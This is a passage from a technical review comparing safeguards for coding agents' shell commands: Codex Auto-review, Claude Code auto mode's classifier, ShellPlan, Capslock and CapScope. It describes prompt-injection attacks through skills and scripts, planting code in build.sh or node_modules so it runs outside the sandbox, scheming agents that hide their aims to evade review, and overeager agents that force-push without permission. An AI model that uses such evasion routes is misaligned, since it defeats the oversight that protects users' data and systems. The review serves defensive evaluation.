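The three selected categories of prompt injection were running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The lower figure of 90.2% also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but if the test had five categories of equal size, the reviewer would have denied only about 77% of the deletion and tampering cases.

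Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases in each test, so the uncertainty in their results is unknown. Their results also can't be compared directly with SkillGuard's, because they measured whether the reviewer denied dangerous actions, while Pan and colleagues measured whether attacks succeeded over whole runs. Neither experiment shows whether a verdict or a capability list would work better on the same commands.

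The published figures are for a reviewer using GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no new model for the reviewer up to 18 November 2026. Version 0.170.0, released that day, changes how Codex selects the reviewer, reserves space in the reviewer's context for certain tool results and lets it reuse its history in some reviews. Earlier in November, OpenAI also documented command rules that require fresh approval from a person, which should let companies keep some decisions away from the reviewer.

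### What happens inside the sandbox

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. People and automated systems that tried to defeat it in tests found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing these cases but don't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check commands.

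Some of the attacks used to test SkillGuard need no access beyond the workspace. For example, one replaces politically sensitive words in a document, which only requires editing a file. In the attack that encrypts the user's files, the default sandbox would stop the agent from sending the passwords away, but the agent could still encrypt any files in the workspace and delete the originals without a review.

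An action inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it later. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. An agent could add malicious code to the copy of Prettier in the project's `node_modules` directory, which Git often ignores. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox without a request for approval.

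The agent could do the same with `build.sh` by adding a line to the script while working inside the sandbox. The user may later run the script from an ordinary terminal, where neither Codex's sandbox nor Auto-review applies.

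## Claude Code auto mode, a classifier that does not read tool results

Auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, also replaces the user's approval with a model's decision. The model is a classifier that works mainly from what the user wrote and what the agent tried to do. It does not read tool results, whereas Codex's reviewer receives them and can open files. Text planted in a script therefore can't directly reach the classifier, but the classifier also can't determine what the script does.

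According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August. Anthropic later made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283.

### What reaches the classifier

Claude Code applies the user's allow, deny and ask rules first. It then automatically approves read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory, because the user can review those edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands that no rule has settled.

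Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)` and `Bash(python*)`, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a script path or an option that the rule's author didn't foresee. A user who once chose "don't ask again" for `./build.sh` has presumably exempted that script from review. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents this by suspending every allow rule for shell commands.

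According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them.

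According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier's input also leaves out read-only calls, such as file reads and searches, but includes `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. That file is often part of the repository, so text from a hostile repository can still reach the classifier through it.

The classifier checks an action against a list of block rules, then exceptions, then what the user asked for. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the remote version history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few hard rules, including one against sending code or secrets to outsiders, apply whatever the user has asked.

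Subagents complicate this reliance on user messages because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's session, so an agent could in effect authorise itself. The classifier therefore reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. For an injection to succeed, the agent must follow it despite the warning, and the classifier, which never receives the injected text, must allow the resulting action.

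### What Anthropic gains and loses by withholding results

Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post `.env`, which often holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". If the agent does so, the classifier receives the upload command but not the instruction. It can still judge the command because the user never asked to send secrets to that address.

When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. It describes adding messages and tool results together, so it isn't clear whether adding tool results alone would have made the classifier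 worse.

Withholding tool results also hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. The classifier also blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when nothing in its input assigns a value to the variable. The agent can clear this block by writing the actual path into the command, but a script's contents are usually too long to include that way.

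Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the facts it lacked. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether there is any. The classifier also checks whether a push would go to a public repository. A hook can attach a note for the classifier to a tool result. In principle, an analyser that reads scripts could use such a note to list what a script can do, though a misleading script could still make the list incomplete.

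Anthropic's servers can now also check actions as part of the session's normal model requests. According to the current documentation, tool results are stripped from the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends, but the documentation doesn't specify what the server's check reads. The trade-off described here may therefore not apply to every current session.

### Three ways to get the same script

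Whether the classifier can find the upload in `build.sh` depends on how the file got there.

| Origin of `build.sh` | What the classifier can read | Default treatment | What reading the file would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it in this session | The text, in the agent's call to the writing tool | Judges the contents when the agent runs it | Little, unless the file has changed |
| It was in the repository at the start | The command `./build.sh` | Trusts the repository | The upload |
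| The agent downloaded it in this session | The download and the command | Blocks it as external code | Whether the script is actually harmful |

When the agent writes a script, Claude Code normally approves the write without review. The classifier is instructed to evaluate the payload when the agent runs the file. If a Python script assembles a shell command, the classifier should work out the assembled command. It can do this only if the relevant text is still in its input, and Claude Code sends only part of the transcript with each check. An edit to an existing script would also normally show only the changed lines.

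When the agent runs a script that was already in the repo, the classifier receives the command, the user's request and `CLAUDE.md`. The agent may have just read the script, but Claude Code withholds both the read call and its result from the classifier. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rule, "The repo the agent starts in is trusted." The classifier could still flag `./build.sh` if it were unrelated to the user's request, but the command looks ordinary after a request to prepare a release. If the agent ran the script's `curl` line directly, the classifier could check the upload against its rules. SkillGuard's mini-agent should list `POST_WEB` whether the line is in the script or run directly.

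The classifier can judge downloaded code without reading it, because the download is itself a tool call. The default rules block commands that fetch a script and run it, as well as commands that run code from an outside repository the agent cloned earlier in the session. These rules work on compiled programs and disguised scripts, which an analyser may fail to understand. They also block harmless code, but the user can override them by asking for that specific action.

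The rule can therefore treat the same code in opposite ways. If the agent clones a project and tries to run its installer, the rule blocks the installer, but the installer counts as trusted if the user cloned the project by hand before starting Claude Code inside it.

A similar exception allows `npm install` by default if the project already declares its dependencies and the agent hasn't changed the list during the session. Willison points out that these conditions wouldn't stop an attack through an unpinned dependency, such as the attack on the Python package LiteLLM that came to light the day he wrote. He remains unconvinced by model-based protection against prompt injection and prefers a sandbox.

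Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, where the agent usually composes the harmful action itself, so the evidence is in its tool calls. SkillGuard addresses third-party skills, where a script may already contain the harmful step before the session begins. For the malicious `file_backup.py` in the Word skill, auto mode's classifier would receive the command that runs the script but not the code that performs the upload. Withholding file contents is therefore a poor choice against a malicious script that the user has already installed, though it is reasonable against a careless agent.

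### How the second stage trades false alarms for misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

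| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can release a flagged action but can't block one that the first stage allowed. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage would wrongly flag about 850 of them, and the second would release about 810 of those. In the exfiltration test, the first stage missed 18 attempts, and the second released 39 that the first had flagged.

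Developers would probably turn off a check that blocked one harmless call in 12. Even if it blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 200 of them would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. But the session continues after a false alarm, and the agent receives the reason for the block and can look for another way to do the work.

The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate might be higher still, because Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and compare different inputs.

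In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push. Reading more files wouldn't fix that mistake. But Anthropic doesn't report results separately for commands that run existing scripts, so the figures don't measure how often the classifier allows harmful commands hidden in a script. The figures also come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

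In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, largely by giving it more context about its environment, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks turned off, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, August 2026), by an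 outside researcher, reported a successful attack.

### How well people review commands

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment on human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

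The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. There were 137 commands that both caught, 800 that only auto mode caught, and six that only the testers caught, so adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

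The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. But the gap is so large that carelessness among paid testers seems unlikely to explain all of it. The 89% figure also means that auto mode let through 11% of the commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

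Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

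Usage data shows a similar lack of scrutiny. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the March article. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness when most commands are harmless, but users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed everything run by an interpreter such as Python or Node. If those are shares of all active users, nearly all the users with a rule had one that permits arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks off.

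### When the user is the fallback

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval, and auto mode continues once the user approves an action. The hardest decisions then go to users, who did much worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. Users may give more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks than to a routine one, but the experiment didn't test that.

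When the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is safer than asking the user. If SkillGuard asked the user whenever its mini-agent failed, and users responded as the testers did, about 86% of the dangerous commands that reached them would run, even though the system would nominally be fail-closed.

The same weakness affects SkillGuard's `confirm` effect. A policy that depends on the user's judgement should ask rarely and reserve `deny` for actions that must never happen. Wording might also help, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject many plans because they want different work done, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

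A capability list could at least show the user that `./build.sh` posts data to the web. But the prompts showed testers the dangerous command and they usually approved it anyway, so better information won't be enough if people have stopped reading them.

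## ShellPlan and other ways to work out effects without a model

Auto-review and auto mode rely on a model's judgement, as does SkillGuard when its mini-agent lists capabilities, but ShellPlan uses no model. Jieyu Li of Fudan University describes it in *ParseGap*, a single-author preprint from November 2026. Li tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that each allowed some commands whose effects the policy forbade. The checker and the shell interpret the command text separately, and the approval covers only the checker's interpretation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists "Approve only exact shell readings" among the rules a harness should follow, and reports that Joshi's own harness doesn't yet meet it.

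### From command text to a plan

ShellPlan removes the second reading by running what it checked. Suppose that the agent proposes the second line of `build.sh` as a command of its own:

`echo "$version" > version.txt`

ShellPlan first compiles the text into a plan, a data structure that records each command and how the commands are joined. A single command in the plan has the form

⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

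where A holds any variables set just for that command, w₀ is the program, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R lists the redirections. In the example, A is empty, w₀ is `echo`, the only argument is the value of `version`, and R contains one write to `version.txt`. The program's name must appear literally in the text, so a command can't take it from a variable. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash. If the text contains anything else, such as `cd`, ShellPlan escalates the command, meaning that it doesn't run it and leaves the decision to the developer.

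Next, ShellPlan checks the plan. The policy must allow the program, and for 20 common utilities, including `grep`, `sort` and `git`, ShellPlan also has a specification of the permitted options and number of operands (arguments that aren't options, usually file names). It rejects any option that isn't in the specification, such as `-o` for `sort`, which writes to a file. The developer therefore doesn't have to think of every dangerous option in advance, as they would with a list of forbidden options. An earlier prototype without these specifications allowed 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted utility had a forbidden effect.

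Git needs an extra check because a repository's configuration can name programs for Git to run. ShellPlan reads that configuration before starting Git and continues only if every setting is on an allowlist.

If the plan passes, ShellPlan carries out `echo` itself and starts every other program directly, with the arguments in the plan. Because it doesn't use a shell, it has to replace `$version` with its value and `*` with file names. It then checks the options again, so a file named `-delete` can't become an option that nobody approved.

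Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan would refuse the example before opening the file, because such a policy allows output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. If the policy allows writing in the workspace, ShellPlan checks that `version.txt` is in the workspace and isn't part of Git's own data. It repeats the check while opening the file for the redirection, in case another program has changed the path, and only then erases the old contents. Li tested this with 1,000 writes while another program kept swapping a directory for a link to somewhere else. ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace, but 741 of the attempts ended in errors that its code didn't handle.

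### What the two theorems guarantee

Under the single-interpretation theorem, if ShellPlan refuses a command, it runs no part of it and opens none of the files in the command's redirections. If ShellPlan approves the command, every process it starts directly is either a step in the approved plan or one of a few fixed, read-only checks, such as reading Git's configuration. It passes no part of the command's original text to a shell.

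Under the effect-containment theorem, if every approved program has a specification, the programs can write only to approved redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and an index that Git refreshes. The only other programs they can start are helpers named in settings that ShellPlan trusts.

This theorem assumes that the attacker controls only the workspace files and the text the agent reads, so the installed programs, environment variables and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy. It also assumes that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of this second assumption by checking whether ShellPlan and the real utilities agreed on which options take the next word as their value. An earlier round of tests found nine disagreements, and a later round found none across 1,213 options. In another 765 runs, Git started no unexpected programs under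 the permitted settings.

A theorem about ShellPlan's design doesn't rule out mistakes in its code. Li's audits found eight security flaws in one version and six in the next. All 21 working attacks failed against the third version, but the audit found a gap in how it protects Git's data. The preprint contains only sketches of the proofs. Li plans to release the full proofs and the code after vendors have had time to fix their checkers, so other researchers can't check either yet.

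Neither theorem protects secrets. Li's threat model doesn't cover reading files outside the workspace, so an approved `cat` command could show the agent a private key. SkillGuard's mini-agent should list `READ_SECRETS` for the same command.

### ShellPlan and a model judge on the same tasks

ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack commands, each of which had produced a forbidden effect when Bash ran it. Many are machine-generated variations, so the number of distinct attacks is much smaller. A gate that refused everything would also allow none of them, so the results on harmless commands matter just as much. In another collection, ShellPlan escalated 12 of the 161 harmless read-only commands and allowed none of the 316 that weren't read-only. Under the same policy, the product checkers that escalated fewer than 4% of the harmless commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316.

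Li also compared ShellPlan with a model judge. Ten models each attempted nine tasks that contained an attack and ten legitimate tasks, under four conditions: no gate, a gate modelled on the checker in the coding agent Roo Code, a judge running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ShellPlan. Escalated commands stayed blocked because nobody was available to approve them, but the agent could try something else.

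| Gate | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Standard tasks completed, of 60 | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed, of 40 | All legitimate tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack and added almost no delay, while the judge took about six seconds per task and missed six attacks. But agents completed 13 fewer legitimate tasks with ShellPlan than with the judge. Twelve of those 13 come from tasks whose prompts deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Agents completed almost the same number of standard tasks with either gate, so the total of 74 depends as much on the mix of tasks as on ShellPlan.

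The number of legitimate tasks an agent completes under ShellPlan also depends on its model. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 legitimate tasks, including all 36 standard ones. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a gate. The smaller models were much worse at finding another way to do the work after a refusal.

The comparison favours fixed rules on attacks, but it doesn't show that ShellPlan would beat SkillGuard's mini-agent. Li doesn't describe the judge as opening scripts or listing capabilities, and a different model or prompt might have missed fewer attacks. Li also designed both ShellPlan and the benchmark. The judge's six misses come from only nine attack tasks, each repeated with ten models, so its miss rate on other attacks could be quite different.

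### Commands that run the project's own code

Li replayed the commands from 60 recorded agent sessions on real software projects to see how ShellPlan would handle ordinary work. In 48 of the sessions, ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only commands. In the other 12, it allowed none of 108, because the agent had started every command with `cd`. Across all the sessions, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals, so supporting those two would remove most of them.

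ShellPlan takes over the shell's work, so it also has to imitate Bash accurately. Its output matched Bash's in all 343 comparisons from the recorded sessions. In a separate collection of 1,523 commands, it allowed only 434, and one of those produced a different result from Bash. Such a mismatch can spoil the agent's work even when ShellPlan runs exactly the plan it approved.

Project scripts are a more serious limit for ShellPlan. It escalates interpreters such as `sh` and `python` and refuses to run programs stored in the workspace, so it would stop `./build.sh` without opening the file. It can allow some `npm` subcommands, and `pytest` if the user's policy permits it, but the effect-containment theorem doesn't cover either because both run the project's code. Under a policy that permitted `pytest`, ShellPlan allowed 398 commands from the recorded sessions, and 44 of them, all runs of `pytest`,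 had effects that the policy forbade.

ShellPlan therefore can't tell a developer that `build.sh` uploads a report, which is the job of SkillGuard's mini-agent.

### Permissions inferred from Android and Go programs

Researchers used ordinary software to infer permissions from code long before coding agents existed. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that works out the largest set of permissions an Android app could need and compares it with the permissions the app requests.

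Stowaway finds the system functions that an Android app calls, then looks up the permissions each one requires in a map. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so Felt and colleagues built the map by modifying Android to record its permission checks and running automated tests on its functions. They found 1,259 functions that required permissions. When they ran Stowaway on 900 apps, it flagged 323 for requesting permissions they didn't need.

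Stowaway has trouble with reflection, in which a Java program chooses a function by name while it is running. Of the 900 apps, 545 used reflection, and 105 contained calls that Stowaway couldn't resolve. Felt and colleagues also checked the warnings for 40 apps by hand and found three false ones, two of which occurred because the apps used a protected resource by running a shell command.

SkillGuard's mini-agent must also work out what the code calls and what each call requires, but it relies on its model's knowledge instead of a map, so it can handle programs that nobody has catalogued. Researchers can test and correct a map entry by entry, which is much harder to do with a model. But maps go out of date. Stowaway's described Android 2.2, and *PScout* (2012) set out to study several versions, for which Google had published no complete specification.

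Overlooking a call also has different consequences for the two tools. Stowaway may report a permission as unnecessary when the app needs it, which a developer can check, whereas SkillGuard may let an attack through if the mini-agent misses a call.

Google's *Capslock* does a similar job for packages written in the programming language Go. It follows a package's function calls, including those in its dependencies, to operations in Go's standard library that need privileges, such as opening a file or a network connection. It treats every branch of the code as one that might run, so it can list file access for a program that never reads a file.

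Capslock deals better than SkillGuard with code it can't follow. According to Google's *Caveats*, Capslock reports launching another program as a separate capability because it can't determine what that program will do. It does the same for calls to C code and for uses of reflection that it can't resolve. If SkillGuard's vocabulary had an entry for unknown effects, the mini-agent could list `POST_WEB` for the upload it found and "unknown" for a compiled program it couldn't read, and the policy could treat the two differently.

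A policy couldn't simply forbid unknown effects, though, because they are common. deps.dev, a Google service that publishes Capslock's results, found that 9% of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses the library for launching other programs. It also found that fewer than 2% of package updates add a capability, so an addition is a useful warning. SkillGuard could store the list for `build.sh` and alert the user when an edit adds `POST_WEB`.

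### Why shell scripts are harder to analyse

Stowaway and Capslock can look for calls to a known set of library functions. But a shell script does most of its work by running other programs, which could be any on the machine, so a tool that analyses the script needs to know what each of those programs does.

*Caruca* (2025) describes two tools that look for bugs in shell scripts. ShellCheck searches for common mistakes, such as using a command with the wrong arguments. Shseer analyzes what a script will do to the file system, using symbols in place of unknown values. In principle, such a tool could establish that the second line of `build.sh` overwrites `version.txt` whatever version number the settings file contains. But Shseer needs a complete specification of every command, stating what must be true of the file system before the command runs and what will be true afterwards.

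Caruca generates these specifications by running each command, recording its requests to the operating system and comparing the file system before and after. This would save a lot of manual work, but a few trial runs can't reveal everything that `npm install` might do. A specification that covers only file system changes would also leave out the upload by `curl`.

ABash, an older tool, found bugs in scripts from several open-source projects. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABash may miss bugs or report false ones because shell scripts can change so much of their own behaviour as they run.

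*NaSh* (2025) proposes running commands in a sandbox and summarising which files they add, change or delete. This would reveal changes made by compiled programs and generated code, which are hard to find by reading. It works less well for `build.sh`, which needs the network for `npm install` and would use that access to send the report before the user saw the summary.

### Combining ShellPlan with the mini-agent

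ShellPlan works best on short commands made up of familiar utilities, while the mini-agent is most useful when a command runs a script. A combined system could send each command to the component that suits it, though neither Li nor Pan and colleagues tested the two together. ShellPlan records a reason whenever it escalates a command, and ordinary software could use that reason to decide where to send it.

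| What ShellPlan finds | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every program has a specification and the policy allows the plan | `git status` | Run the plan without calling a model |
| The plan breaks a fixed rule | `sort -o names.txt` under a read-only policy | Block the command or ask the user |
| The command runs project code | `./build.sh` | Have the mini-agent read the script, then check its list against the live policy |
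| The command uses unsupported syntax | A command that begins with `cd` | Ask the main agent to rewrite it |

The mini-agent shouldn't be able to overrule a fixed rule, because an attacker who misled the agent could then get a command approved that ShellPlan had correctly refused. The agent's list of effects should be used only when ShellPlan can't determine them.

Some commands would never reach the mini-agent, which would save time and remove the risk of a false report. In Li's recorded sessions, ShellPlan allowed 348 of 1,457 commands (about 24%) under a read-only policy. Support for `cd` and a policy that permitted some writing should increase that share. For these commands, the plan contains the exact paths of any redirections, so SkillGuard could apply a constraint such as "workspace only" without relying on a model to report them. SkillGuard would need a separate rule for private files,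 since ShellPlan doesn't treat reading them as an attack.

Installing ShellPlan as an ordinary hook would lose its main advantage, because after a hook approves the command, the coding agent passes the text to Bash, which parses it again. To avoid this, ShellPlan has to replace the shell tool and run the plan itself. Li did this in Codex by turning off the built-in shell and giving the agent a ShellPlan tool. The tool stopped all five read-only attacks that had worked against Codex's own checker. However, it ran outside Codex's sandbox, which a combined system would have to restore to run project scripts safely.

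The sandbox matters because Bash still has to run `build.sh` after the mini-agent approves it, and Bash may interpret the script differently than the mini-agent did. ShellPlan solves the same problem for the command itself.

### CapScope and permissions for each agent

A correct list of capabilities still has to be checked against the right permissions, and a session may contain several agents with different jobs. CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, keeps a separate set of permissions for each agent. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model is given only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent delegates work, the subagent receives only part of what that limit allows, so a subagent that runs the tests can't edit the source code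 even though another agent can. CapScope then checks every tool call without a model. In tests on five small Python repairs, the injected action succeeded in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, in 33 with a single policy written for the task and shared by all the agents, and in 47 with no restrictions. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope, 68 with the shared policy and 72 without restrictions, but runs with CapScope took 316 seconds on average instead of 145. Separate permissions might also keep one skill from using another's permissions in SkillGuard, if each skill ran in its own subagent. They wouldn't show what a script does, and CapScope relies on a sandbox to contain any project code that a permitted command runs.
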